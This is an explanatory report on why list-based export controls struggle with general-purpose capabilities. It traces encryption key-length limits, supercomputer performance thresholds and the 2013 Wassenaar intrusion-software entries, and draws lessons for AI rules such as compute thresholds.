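# Why list-based controls struggle with general-purpose capabilities, and what that means for AI rules

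## What is a control list, and when is a capability general-purpose?

Export controls are laws that require a company or person to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical information abroad. Most rely on a control list, an official list of items that need an export license. Each entry on the list describes an item by its technical features or its function. Besides weapons, governments list dual-use items such as vacuum pumps, lasers, chemical reactors and encryption software, which have civilian uses and also military or otherwise harmful ones.

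Control lists suit objects whose dangerous versions differ measurably from the ordinary ones. Tools that serve almost any purpose are harder to describe in an entry. The best-known dispute began in 2013, when governments added entries concerning "intrusion software", roughly programs that get past a computer's defenses. Security researchers objected that the wording covered their own protective work. Legislators and AI companies now write rules in a similar form, naming dangerous capabilities, forbidden uses or permitted tools. Whether those rules will have the same problem depends a good deal on legal details, and several key terms are narrower than they sound.

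### Who writes the lists

Four groups of governments negotiate the main international lists. Three cover chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and nuclear technology. The fourth, the Wassenaar Arrangement, covers conventional arms and dual-use items, including computers and most software. Its founders reached agreement in December 1995, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative. They meant it to replace COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies had restricted strategic exports during the Cold War. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists 42 member states, including Russia and Ukraine. At their December 2025 meeting, members revised the entries on lasers and imaging sensors and removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that they no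 longer considered militarily significant.

Bauer, Brockmann and colleagues, in *The export control regimes*, describe all four groups as politically binding agreements that operate by consensus and take effect through national and regional law. A Wassenaar decision therefore doesn't bind exporters until a member writes it into its own rules, which takes time. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs dual-use export controls, adopted decisions from the 2016 meeting in August 2017 through its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2016 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2017). In the European Union, changes that the four groups made during 2024 took effect in November 2025 through the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025). The Commission announced the next update, covering decisions from 2025, in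 September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

Consensus also means that one member can block a new entry. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that a Russian veto stopped several additions to the Wassenaar lists, and that a growing number of states and the EU then adopted controls on the same items themselves. National agencies can act without any international decision. In November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* extended the license requirement for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for US-headquartered companies that meet reporting rules. BIS made the rule effective on publication and invited comments for 60 days afterwards.

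### From classification to license

In the US system, as is usual, an exporter first checks whether the rules apply. Under BIS's *§ 734.1 Introduction*, someone whose item and activity both fall outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) has no duties under them.

The exporter then classifies the item by looking for an entry that matches it. The US list has ten numbered categories, such as materials processing (2) and computers (4). Each category has five lettered groups, for equipment (A), production and test equipment (B), materials (C), software (D) and technology (E). Entry 2A226, an example in BIS's *Definitions of Terms*, is therefore for materials-processing equipment. It covers valves that have a nominal size of 5 millimeters or more and a bellows seal, and are made entirely of or lined with aluminum, nickel or certain of their alloys. A manufacturer can check these technical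 parameters against the drawings without knowing who will buy the valve.

Whether a listed item needs a license depends on its destination and on the reasons for control given in its entry, such as national security or nuclear nonproliferation. Separate prohibitions apply to particular buyers and uses. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* covers all of these before license exceptions, which are standing permissions to export a listed item without applying for a license if the exporter meets certain conditions. One exception, called STA, allows exports of specified items to relatively low-risk destinations if the parties exchange notices and written assurances against diversion.

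If no exception fits, the exporter applies for a license. BIS explains what it expects in an application most clearly in its guidance on deemed exports, which matter greatly to laboratories and software companies. A deemed export occurs when someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there. The law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A conversation or a look at equipment can count as a release if it reveals the technology. The rule does not cover permanent residents of the United States or certain protected groups, such as refugees.

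BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) allows one foreign person per application. The employer has to supply the person's passport, visa and résumé, the list number of the technology, and a plan for keeping it from unauthorized colleagues. The employer must also describe the intended work in detail; "for research purposes" is not enough. BIS's policy is to approve the application if it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion to other uses or users and the employer accepts the license conditions, which normally include a yearly report. This burden is manageable for one engineer on one project, but a team with members in a dozen countries who share findings daily would face it many times over.

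### The terms that decide hard cases

Many entries reach beyond the listed object to the parts, software and know-how behind it. Two phrases set how far.

The first is "specially designed". BIS's definition covers a broad set of items, then releases many of them. It covers any item whose development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the performance or function in the entry, and any part, accessory or software for use in or with a listed item. It then releases screws, washers and wire, whatever their shape, and any part with an equivalent already in production for an uncontrolled product. It also releases a part or program that its maker developed as a general-purpose item, with no particular product or type of product in mind, but the maker must be able to show this from documents of the time, such as design papers or marketing plans.

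BIS uses a garage door opener to illustrate the first half of the test, under which the mere possibility of misuse does not make an item "specially designed". One entry covers equipment specially designed to set off explosive charges electrically. A garage door opener could send a signal to do this, but the entry does not cover it because short range and simple encoding are not properties of a good detonator. The entry would cover a device with longer range, interference-resistant encoding and signals specific to blasting caps.

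The word "required" similarly narrows controls on technology. In export law, technology means the information needed to develop, produce or use an item, in any form from blueprints to speech. Only the portion peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled level counts as required. BIS gives the example of a product that needs a license if it runs at 400 megahertz or more. Using techniques A, B and C, a factory can make a version that runs at 399 megahertz. Adding D and E takes it past 400. Only D and E are "required" technology, even though the factory also needs A, B and C to make the controlled product.

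That reasoning is easier to apply when an entry contains a number than when it contains only a function. For an entry on aircraft specially designed for military use, for example, BIS treats any technology peculiar to making an aircraft "for military use" as required, however minor. States also differ in how strictly they interpret "specially designed", as SIPRI notes in an analysis of export controls on AI, so the same software can need a license in one country but not in another.

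These questions mostly don't arise for published material. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the online edition of the US federal regulations, unclassified technology and software are no longer subject to the EAR once someone has made them available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. Posting them on an open website or presenting them at a conference open to the interested public is enough. The exemption also covers a manuscript sent to a journal's editors or reviewers, or to researchers doing fundamental research, if the author intends the content to become public. It does not cover a private report of the same finding to one company. Two kinds of published material stay controlled: encryption software that doesn't meet extra conditions, and files posted online that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can turn directly into a firearm or its frame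 or receiver.

The last of these terms works without an entry. A catch-all control applies to unlisted items because of their intended use or user. In SIPRI's summary, such controls cover unlisted software and technology bound for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems, and for military use in countries under a United Nations arms embargo. (BIS also uses "catch-all" for something else, a list paragraph that covers unnamed parts specially designed for a listed item.)

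### A machine tool and an interpreter

The same computer-controlled milling machine can cut metal parts for medical implants or for missiles. The current official measure of its precision is "unidirectional positioning repeatability". A tester repeatedly moves one axis of the machine to the same target positions from one direction and records how widely the stopping points scatter, then does the same from the other direction. BIS uses the smaller of the two results, calculated under the international standard ISO 230-2:2014, as the value for that axis.

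Suppose an axis scores 0.8 micrometers forward and 1.1 backward. Its value is 0.8. If the limit in the entry were 1 micrometer (a round figure for illustration), the axis would meet the accuracy criterion, although it would not have done so on the backward result alone. The exporter would then check the other features in the entry, such as the type of machine and its axes. Instead of testing every machine, the maker may measure five machines of a model and use the average for each axis as the model's stated value. An inspector who doubts the figure can repeat the measurement.

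Consider an interpreter, a program that reads instructions in a programming language such as Python and carries them out. Many interpreters are free to download, so they count as published and fall outside the controls at the first step. This depends on how the developer distributes the program, not on what it can do. To reach the later steps, suppose a company sells its interpreter only under private contracts.

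The scope step now clearly places the program under the EAR, but the procedure breaks down at classification. One could measure the interpreter's speed or memory use, but no value of either separates harmful interpreters from harmless ones. The same copy can run a payroll calculation or a break-in at a hospital network. The difference lies in the user's instructions, which do not exist yet when the exporter fills in the form.

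The interpreter may well run on listed equipment, which would bring it under "specially designed", but the release for general-purpose software would exclude it if the company kept its design papers. It is not "required" either because, like techniques A, B and C in the 400-megahertz example, it is useful on both sides of the control threshold and not peculiarly responsible for performance on either. SIPRI takes much the same view of basic machine-learning algorithms. That leaves only the catch-all control, which raises questions about the customer.

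A general-purpose capability is an ability that serves many ends, so harm depends on who uses it and for what. An interpreter is a clear example. Some capabilities are more general-purpose than others. A milling machine also serves many ends, but the sensitive uses tend to need unusual precision and most workshops do not, so accuracy can be an imperfect proxy for danger. An interpreter has no measurable property that can serve as this kind of proxy. The idea also differs from BIS's release for general-purpose items, which depends on what the developer intended. A company might lose the release by building an interpreter for one particular machine, even though the program is just as versatile.

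An official could still write an entry for the interpreter. "Software that carries out instructions supplied by its user" would include every interpreter, along with web browsers and spreadsheets. Catching harmless cases is called over-inclusion. "Interpreters specially designed to run attack programs" would exclude the browsers, but it would also miss the ordinary interpreters that run attack programs perfectly well. Missing harmful cases is called under-inclusion. Any entry makes some errors of both kinds, and redrafting to reduce one kind usually increases the other. With a good parameter the increase can be small, because few harmless items fall on the wrong side of the line. For the interpreter both drafts are bad, and it is hard to see what wording between them would do better.

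### Why states use lists anyway

Given these limits, a government might prefer to ask who is buying and for what purpose in every sale, as catch-all controls do. But the exporter then has to investigate each customer and judge intentions from thin evidence. BIS publishes "know your customer" guidance and a set of red flags to help. With a list, the exporter can do most of the work once per product, before any customer appears. The maker of a valve too small for entry 2A226 can rule that entry out for good, and a maker whose product matches an entry knows early enough to plan for a license or change the design. Officials also save effort because they can focus on the minority of exports that match an entry.

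Lists also make it easier for countries to act together. If one state controls a machine tool and its neighbor does not, the buyer goes to the neighbor. A shared technical description guards against this and is easy for other states to adopt. The EU and US lists use the same ten numbered categories, and Bauer and colleagues observe that a growing number of states outside the four groups apply their lists too. Countries may also find it easier to agree on an object's properties than on who is dangerous. Russia and Ukraine could hardly agree on a list of untrustworthy customers, but both were members of the Wassenaar Arrangement when it revised its entries on lasers by consensus in December 2025.

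## How did control lists cope with encryption and fast computers?

Before governments tried to control intrusion software, they tried to control encryption and fast computers. Banks and universities needed these technologies as much as armies did. Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. For each technology, officials used a number to separate harmless exports from dangerous ones: key length for encryption and calculation speed for computers.

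### Encryption as a munition

After the Second World War, almost all buyers of encryption equipment were armies and governments, so the United States put it on the munitions list, which the State Department ran separately from the Commerce Department's dual-use list. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, describe the problems this caused once businesses wanted encryption too. Every export needed its own license naming the product and the actual customer. Approval took weeks or months, often longer than a company allowed for buying a whole computer system. Software firms also sold through resellers, who might not know the final buyer or want to reveal the name. Munitions law also let officials block a sale even if the buyer could get an equivalent product from another country.

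Diffie and Landau both worked at Sun Microsystems, a computer maker with an interest in looser rules, but their account of why encryption was hard to classify is hard to dispute. Some equipment was plainly military, such as the devices that identify aircraft to military radar, but an encryption program on an office computer worked the same way for a general as for a banker. Officials tried to sort such programs by strength, as a law might sort guns by caliber. Caliber can separate military guns from civilian ones because civilians have little use for artillery, but a bank that transfers a billion dollars needs encryption as strong as any army's.

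The strength of encryption was easy to state as a key length in bits. If an encryption method has no design flaw, an attacker has to try the possible keys one after another, and each added bit doubles the number of keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many, and the extra 16 bits add almost no work for the user.

In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security agreed on quick approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. The compromise served neither users nor the NSA well. A personal computer of the time could find a 40-bit key in about a month, which was too soon for product plans or personnel files that had to stay secret for longer. Even encryption this weak would have hampered the NSA if enough people had used it, because interception equipment has only a fraction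 of a second to select which messages to record.

The government then looked for a way to permit strong encryption and still read it. Its Clipper system of 1993 used 80-bit keys, and federal agencies would hold a copy of each key, split into parts. Few customers wanted it. In late 1996 the government offered to let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop systems that allowed keys to be recovered. It dropped that condition in September 1998. By then, Diffie and Landau report, users around the world had come to expect 128 bits.

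### Printed code and the Bernstein case

The key-length limit also relied on encryption being a product with a seller who could apply for a license. Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in encryption, wrote an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) and released it free in 1991. Its keys were far longer than the rules allowed, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated for more than a year, then dropped the case without giving a reason.

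Diffie and Landau suspect that a book was part of the reason. MIT Press had published PGP's source code, the human-readable text of the program, in a typeface that scanners could easily read, so anyone abroad with a scanner could turn the printed code back into a computer file. The government did not challenge the book. It maintained that source code needed a license in electronic form, but it did not say the same about printed code.

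In June 1992, Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, sent the State Department the source code of an encryption algorithm called Snuffle, with papers explaining it, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. After trying to establish how the export rules applied, Bernstein sued. In 1996 a federal district court held that the First Amendment protected the code as speech. The court struck down the State Department's rules as a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before publishing.

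That December President Clinton moved control of nonmilitary encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which put it on the dual-use list. Researchers still had to ask permission, but now from Commerce. Bernstein added Commerce to the suit and won again in 1997 on the same reasoning, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*.

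The government appealed, but in May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel upheld the ruling by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). The panel objected that the rules burdened scientific expression before publication, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate procedural safeguards. In September the court withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place. The government issued new export rules in January 2000, and the court accepted its argument that these had made the dispute moot. The case therefore produced no binding appellate ruling on whether a government may require a license to publish code.

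### The rules of 2000

By 1999 the US government was under pressure to loosen its encryption controls. A bill to do so had passed all five House committees with jurisdiction. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying commercial software, but that software would not have strong encryption until its makers could export it. European cooperation was weakening too. In 1998 the United States had persuaded the other Wassenaar members to lift controls on mass-market encryption only for keys of up to 64 bits. Then reports emerged that ECHELON, a US-led interception network, monitored commercial communications in Europe, and governments there became keener on strong encryption.

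The January 2000 rules largely replaced key length as a test with how a company sold its product, and to whom. "Retail" products, which sellers distributed widely and did not tailor to each user, needed a one-time review that the government was meant to finish within 30 days. For other products, the rules treated commercial and government customers differently. Equipment for protecting large communications networks could not count as retail; Diffie and Landau point out that national networks were the main target of US interception. Someone who posted open-source code online only had to notify the government. That summer, the European Union and then the United States removed most remaining license requirements for trade among the EU and a group of close partners.

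Much of this is still in place. License Exception ENC covers many encryption products, some only after a 30-day review by BIS. Some exporters must also report their products or sales to BIS periodically. The requirements are lighter for mass-market products, and in 2021 BIS dropped the yearly report for most of them. It also stopped requiring notice for published source code, unless the code uses nonstandard cryptography.

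### What the encryption controls achieved, and at what cost

Diffie and Landau opposed the controls but conclude that they "succeeded for forty" of the fifty years in which the United States used them to hold back the spread of encryption. They explain that most companies sold the exportable version everywhere, for commercial reasons. A typical US computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Security works best if engineers build it in from the start, and a second, stronger version for the home market was expensive. Selling one also showed foreign customers that theirs was weaker.

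This was a success for the intelligence agencies, because a rule about exports also kept encryption weak at home, where no law restricted its use, but it left everyone else worse off. In 1996, a National Research Council panel of sixteen experts, thirteen of whom had security clearances, concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm and recommended looser controls.

Some of the harm came much later. In the 1990s engineers gave web browsers and servers an "export-grade" mode, with 512-bit keys for the public-key step that sets up a connection. Public-key methods need longer keys than the methods discussed above, so 512 bits was weak. Many servers still supported this mode in 2015, when researchers disclosed two attacks called FREAK and Logjam. In both, an attacker positioned between a browser and a server altered their opening messages so that they fell back on export-grade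 keys, which the attacker could by then break with rented or university computers. FREAK also relied on a bug in browsers, and Logjam on a weakness in the protocol. Developers share the blame, since they could have removed the old mode at any time after 2000, but they would have had no reason to write it without the export rules.

### A speed limit for computers

Supercomputers in the early 1990s looked much easier to control than encryption software, which could leave the country as a file or a book. They were large machines, and only a few manufacturers, mostly American or Japanese, made them. The US government worried that these machines would help other states design nuclear weapons and run military operations. It measured their performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which the exporter calculated from the computer's design.

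*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a study for Congress, records the limits up to 2002. From 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers by the risk of weapons proliferation or diversion. The table covers tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) set the 2006 limit in a new unit, the weighted teraflop (WT). WorldECR (2017), a trade journal, reported the 2017 limit.

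| Year | Level above which a civilian buyer in tier 3 needed a license |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS (before the tiers) |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS (before the tiers) |
| 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS |
| 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| 2006 | 0.75 WT |
| 2017 | 16 WT |

Military buyers at first had lower limits than civilian buyers, 2,000 MTOPS in 1996 and 6,500 in 1999. In 2000 the government merged the two levels at 28,000 MTOPS. It called this a "realistic and enforceable control level" because computers of that speed were widely on sale (Federal Register, 2000). This justification was based on the market and did not address what a buyer could do with 28,000 MTOPS.

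### How a threshold ages

Suppose that computer performance doubles every 18 months. A product at a tenth of the limit speed would reach the limit after about 3.3 doublings, or five years. A product at half the limit would reach it in 18 months, and one at a hundredth in ten years. In general, the time left is the doubling time multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the limit to the product's present speed. Raising the limit tenfold therefore adds only five years. The same arithmetic applies to a fixed training-compute threshold in an AI statute if compute grows at that rate.

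Ordinary products did catch up. McLoughlin and Fergusson estimated that most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, 30 to 60 times the level that defined a supercomputer in 1992.

Legal procedure added delay. A 1997 law required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before shipping a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and made the President wait six months after reporting to Congress before raising that threshold. At the assumed rate, performance grows by 26 percent in six months. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days. The same law required US officials to check on the computers after delivery. Tier 3 countries received 390 of these computers in the first reporting year, according to BIS's *Commerce Report* (1999). By January 2002, about 700 checks were outstanding, some of them for computers no longer fast enough to need a license. China's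 control over the timing of visits also contributed to the backlog.

But technical progress explains only part of the increases. *Export Controls* (2002), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted seven revisions to the limit between 1993 and January 2002. Together they raised it nearly a thousandfold in eight years, whereas doubling every 18 months would have raised it about fortyfold. Some of the difference came from manufacturers putting more processors into each machine; the 2002 limit corresponded to a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips. The rest of the difference seems to reflect a decision to loosen the controls.

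Officials also lost track of limits that appeared in more than one rule. BIS acknowledged in 2006 that a related figure of 500 MTOPS, in a section on how agencies process license applications, had been "repeatedly overlooked" while BIS and its predecessor raised the main limit several times. An entry for anti-terrorism controls still began at 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of Intel's 386 processor from the 1980s. BIS kept that limit and converted it into the new unit.

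### Clusters and a new unit

A limit on each machine works only if buyers cannot combine several smaller ones. By the late 1990s, they could link ordinary computers into a cluster that divided up a calculation. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the control system ineffective for this reason. Engineers had used readily available parts to build clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, while a single computer needed a license for export to tier 3 countries if it exceeded 28,000. The report included a photograph of a cluster at a research center in India. A technical committee had examined three alternatives to MTOPS, and GAO found that none would solve the problem.

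MTOPS was also a poor way to rank individual machines. The formula counted the many short, simple operations that cheap processors performed for multimedia, so it overstated those processors' value for scientific work by up to a factor of two. It understated the value of vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and which US agencies considered more important for national security.

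The Wassenaar members agreed on a replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance, in December 2005. It counts only calculations on numbers at least 64 bits long and multiplies the result by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others, to reflect how much of its peak speed each type tends to achieve in practice. A vector machine with a peak of one trillion such calculations per second scores 0.9 WT, above the 2006 limit of 0.75. An ordinary cluster with the same peak scores 0.3 and needs no license on this ground. It would have to be two and a half times as fast to reach the limit.

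This was an improvement because the number now measured the feature officials cared about. But BIS described the 0.3 weight as a rough approximation, and it chose a limit of 0.75 WT partly because China had already built clusters of comparable power. The new limit also became outdated, though more slowly. It was 16 WT by 2017, about 21 times the original figure, and the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's control list has 70 WT in an entry last amended in 2023.

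Changing the unit did not settle what level of computing was dangerous either. The 1997 law required the President to justify each increase by reporting on foreign availability, possible military uses and the effect on national security. GAO found the reports inadequate in 2000 and 2002, and its *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reached the same conclusion about the switch to weighted teraflops. Defense Department officials told the auditors that the 2002 limit depended on the market and on what the administration thought it could control. Computers at or below that limit met 98 percent of the department's military computing needs.

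### Did the controls buy useful time?

There is a reasonable case that control lists coped, particularly with fast computers. GAO's *Export Controls*, testimony based on a September 1998 report, found that countries such as China and Russia could not freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. US manufacturers reported no sales lost to foreign competitors there. At that point the limit restricted something buyers could not easily get elsewhere.

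Clusters were also a poorer substitute for purpose-built machines than one would expect from their MTOPS ratings. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that a cluster was easier to build than to run. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of separate problems and move the data by hand. A Defense Department analysis of October 2001 concluded that clusters did not match the capabilities of a purpose-built machine. GAO therefore criticized the 2002 increase in the limit because it spared other countries this trouble. It also found that the government had raised the limit too early. The President's report had named ten companies whose 32-processor Itanium servers would make 190,000 MTOPS widely available by early 2002, but by May only Unisys was producing one. The State Department replied that clustering had made effective control impossible anyway.

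By then the controls burdened exporters fairly little, because the limit had risen far above the performance of ordinary computers on the market. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 license applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved all but one.

The value of the delay depends on the use. The designers of the first atomic bombs used slide rules, and the designers of the F-22 fighter used a 958-MTOPS supercomputer. Simulating a nuclear explosion requires data from real tests, which few countries have. For those countries, faster computers can reduce the number of further tests and make a weapons program easier to hide. A 2001 Energy Department study concluded that computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help China's weapon designers, but US rules had let civilian buyers in China get computers above that speed without a license since 1999.

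Some buyers evaded the rules. Russia obtained 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory, but moved them to a commercial center after two years of negotiation. A Chinese military institute acquired a Sun machine through a distributor in Hong Kong, and the United States got it back within the year. Nobody could have recalled PGP, because a state with one copy of a program can make as many as it likes. A state with one supercomputer can't duplicate it so easily, and will soon want a faster one. AI chips are like supercomputers in this respect, while model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, are like programs.

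McLoughlin and Fergusson credit COCOM's controls with holding back Eastern bloc technology over the Cold War as a whole. Outsiders saw how far it had fallen behind when the bloc collapsed. Central planning must account for some of that gap, but it is difficult to say how much. The later record is not much clearer. Congress and the Defense Department's own rules required regular studies of how technology exports were affecting foreign militaries, but the department had not completed them when GAO asked for them in 2002.

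## What did the 2013 entries on intrusion software cover?

In December 2013 the Wassenaar members added entries for surveillance technology. Unlike the encryption and computer controls, which each relied on a number, these entries only described what a product does. Several covered intrusion software, and one covered systems that monitor internet traffic. All of them came out of the same campaign against selling surveillance products to repressive governments, but security researchers objected mainly to those on intrusion software.

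### Surveillance sales and the Arab Spring

During the Arab Spring, the uprisings that spread across the Middle East and North Africa from late 2010, journalists and activists found that European companies had been supplying surveillance technology to some of the governments under threat. The French company Amesys had supplied Libya with an internet surveillance system, and the Italian company Area had a contract to build a monitoring system for Syria's state telecommunications company. Documents that surfaced in Egypt showed that the British company Gamma had offered its FinFisher spyware to the security services. FinFisher can secretly run commands on a target's computer and copy passwords, screenshots, microphone recordings and Skype chats, according to Eurasia Review's *Exporting Surveillance*.

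Two years of campaigning followed. The campaign drew on company documents from WikiLeaks, newspaper investigations and technical research by Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that studies spyware, according to Privacy International's *International Agreement Reached Controlling Export Of Mass And Intrusive Surveillance Technology*. Britain then proposed a control on "Advanced Persistent Threat Software and related equipment (offensive cyber tools)", which became the entries on intrusion software. France proposed the entry on internet monitoring after evidence emerged about a French supplier, according to Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that opposed the US version of the rules, accepted that human rights concerns lay behind both proposals and told BIS it was familiar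 with them (EFF, 2015).

In 2012, Britain had reportedly used an older entry against the spyware FinFisher because it contained encryption, which was incidental to the spying. The 2013 entries were an attempt to describe the spying itself.

### The definition

A program has to meet two conditions to count as intrusion software. First, someone must have specially designed or modified it to avoid detection by "monitoring tools" or to defeat "protective countermeasures". Second, it must extract data, modify system or user data, or modify the "standard execution path" of a program so that the device carries out instructions from outside. The device can be a computer or anything else that connects to a network, including a phone or a smart meter.

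The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* gives the full text, with notes on the terms. Monitoring tools include antivirus programs, firewalls and intrusion detection systems. Protective countermeasures are techniques for ensuring that code runs safely, and the notes give three examples. Data Execution Prevention stops a processor from treating stored data as instructions. Address space layout randomization puts the parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory. Sandboxing confines a program to a limited part of the system.

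A program must meet both conditions to count as intrusion software. A backup program that openly copies a user's files doesn't count, because it extracts data but has no need to avoid detection or defeat security measures. FinFisher's spyware meets both conditions because its makers designed it to get past antivirus software and collect data.

The definition excludes hypervisors, which run several virtual computers on one machine; debuggers, which programmers use to pause and inspect a running program; and software reverse-engineering tools, which help people figure out how a program works without its source code. It also excludes digital rights management software, and asset tracking or recovery software that a manufacturer, administrator or user installs, for instance to find a stolen laptop.

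### What the entries listed

The members did not put intrusion software itself on the control list. They listed three things connected with it:

- **4.A.5:** systems, equipment and components that their makers specially designed or modified to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software
- **4.D.4:** software that its makers specially designed or modified to do any of these four things
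- **4.E.1.c:** technology for the development of intrusion software

In the US numbering, these entries are 4A005, 4D004 and 4E001.c. More general entries also cover the software for developing or producing the listed products, and the technology for developing, producing or using them. In the Federal Register (2022), BIS later described the listed hardware and software as "command and delivery platforms".

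The entries cover only some parts of a commercial spyware suite. In *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies*, a 2015 paper for the digital-rights group Access, Collin Anderson reviewed the leaked catalogs and manuals of FinFisher and its Italian competitor Hacking Team. The program installed on a target's phone is intrusion software, so it is not listed, although FinFisher charged at least €1,170 for each device. The console on which an officer views the collected material comes under 4.D.4, as does the server that gathers the material if the company sells it as software. Equipment for delivering the spyware through an internet provider's network comes under 4.A.5.

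The drafters listed the equipment around spyware but not the spyware itself, because antivirus companies and researchers constantly send each other malware samples, often across borders, and a control on malware would have hindered this. Experts who drafted the entries gave this explanation to the campaign group Privacy International, according to its *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*. Britain also had a commercial reason to be careful, because its government was spending £860 million over five years, partly to build up the country's cybersecurity industry. Negotiators told contributors to Just Security, a site on security law, that they wanted to curb systems such as FinFisher and not researchers' exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of flaws in programs.

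The platforms were also a more practical target than malware samples, which are single files. A police force that buys a spyware suite needs installation, training and regular updates. Anderson cites a 2010 contract for Oman that included 45 billable days of analysis, installation and training, then a year of bug fixes and new releases. During that time, the seller can notice if the system moves or its use changes. A license condition can therefore still have an effect after delivery, which was never true of a free program such as PGP.

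### Six products

When the United States proposed its version of the rules in 2015, Bratus (2015), a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, sent BIS a comment comparing the wording with the tools used in ordinary security work. The table applies the 2013 wording of the entries to six products and marks which interpretations are Bratus's.

| Product | What counts as intrusion software | What the entries list |
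|---|---|---|
| Commercial spyware suite | The program on the target's device | The console, server and delivery equipment |
| Penetration-testing framework | The exploits it generates | The framework, unless it is free to all or on unrestricted retail sale |
| Malware sandbox | Much of the malware that analysts run in it | The sandbox, on Bratus's reading, with the same exemptions |
| Ransomware recovery tool | The tool itself, on Bratus's reading | Software specially designed to deliver or operate the tool |
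| Automatic updater | Normally nothing; for some third-party updaters, the update, on Bratus's reading | Normally nothing; for the same cases, the updater |
| Proof-of-concept exploit | The exploit | Unpublished technology for developing it |

Penetration testers try to break into a computer system with the owner's permission, to find its weaknesses before an attacker does. Penetration-testing frameworks automate this work by generating and delivering exploits, and BIS agreed that the entries covered such products.

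The malware sandbox is a less obvious case. It is an isolated environment in which analysts run captured malware and record what it does (the protective sandboxing in the definition is different). Many antivirus products contain one. Its whole purpose is to operate malware and communicate with it, and 4.D.4 lists software for doing that, regardless of who does it or why. BIS invited comments and said the only defensive products it knew its rule would catch were penetration-testing tools, but the malware sandbox seems to be another clear example.

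Bratus gives the example of a recovery tool that Cisco released for victims of TeslaCrypt, a program that encrypted people's files and demanded payment. The tool bypassed protections on the infected computer and extracted the key so that victims could unlock their files. Bratus considers it classic intrusion software. The exclusion for user-installed programs would not obviously help, because it covers only asset tracking and recovery, and the drafters presumably had lost devices in mind, not locked files. The tool itself would still not need a license, but a networked service built to distribute or run it might need one.

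BIS said that automatic updaters were not covered, because a program that updates itself may interact with protections but does not defeat them. *BIS Cybersecurity FAQs Reach the Right Result for All the Wrong Reasons*, a post by an export lawyer on Export Law Blog, supports the result but calls the reasoning "dicey at best". Bratus pointed to a harder case. Power companies and banks run some programs for twenty years or more, long after the maker has stopped supporting them. If another company writes a security fix, its updater may have to get past checks that the original maker added to prevent changes. Whether the updater is covered then seems to depend on whether the original maker approved the update.

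A proof-of-concept exploit shows that a flaw is real by making a program do something harmless but unintended, such as opening the calculator. BIS said that a researcher could send one to a foreign software company without a license, even in private. It also said that the controls did not cover information about a flaw and its causes, but did cover information on making an exploit work reliably against protections. Software companies most need to hear about the flaws that attackers can exploit reliably, because existing protections block attacks on many of the others. A good report to such a company might therefore contain both controlled and uncontrolled information.

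BIS also tried to narrow the definition by saying that malware which only leaves evidence of a successful break-in, or which destroys data, would not count. The definition's wording gives little support for this. As Bratus pointed out, a program can leave such evidence only by making the computer carry out outside instructions, and destroying data is hard to distinguish from modifying it.

### Did "specially designed" and the exemptions solve this?

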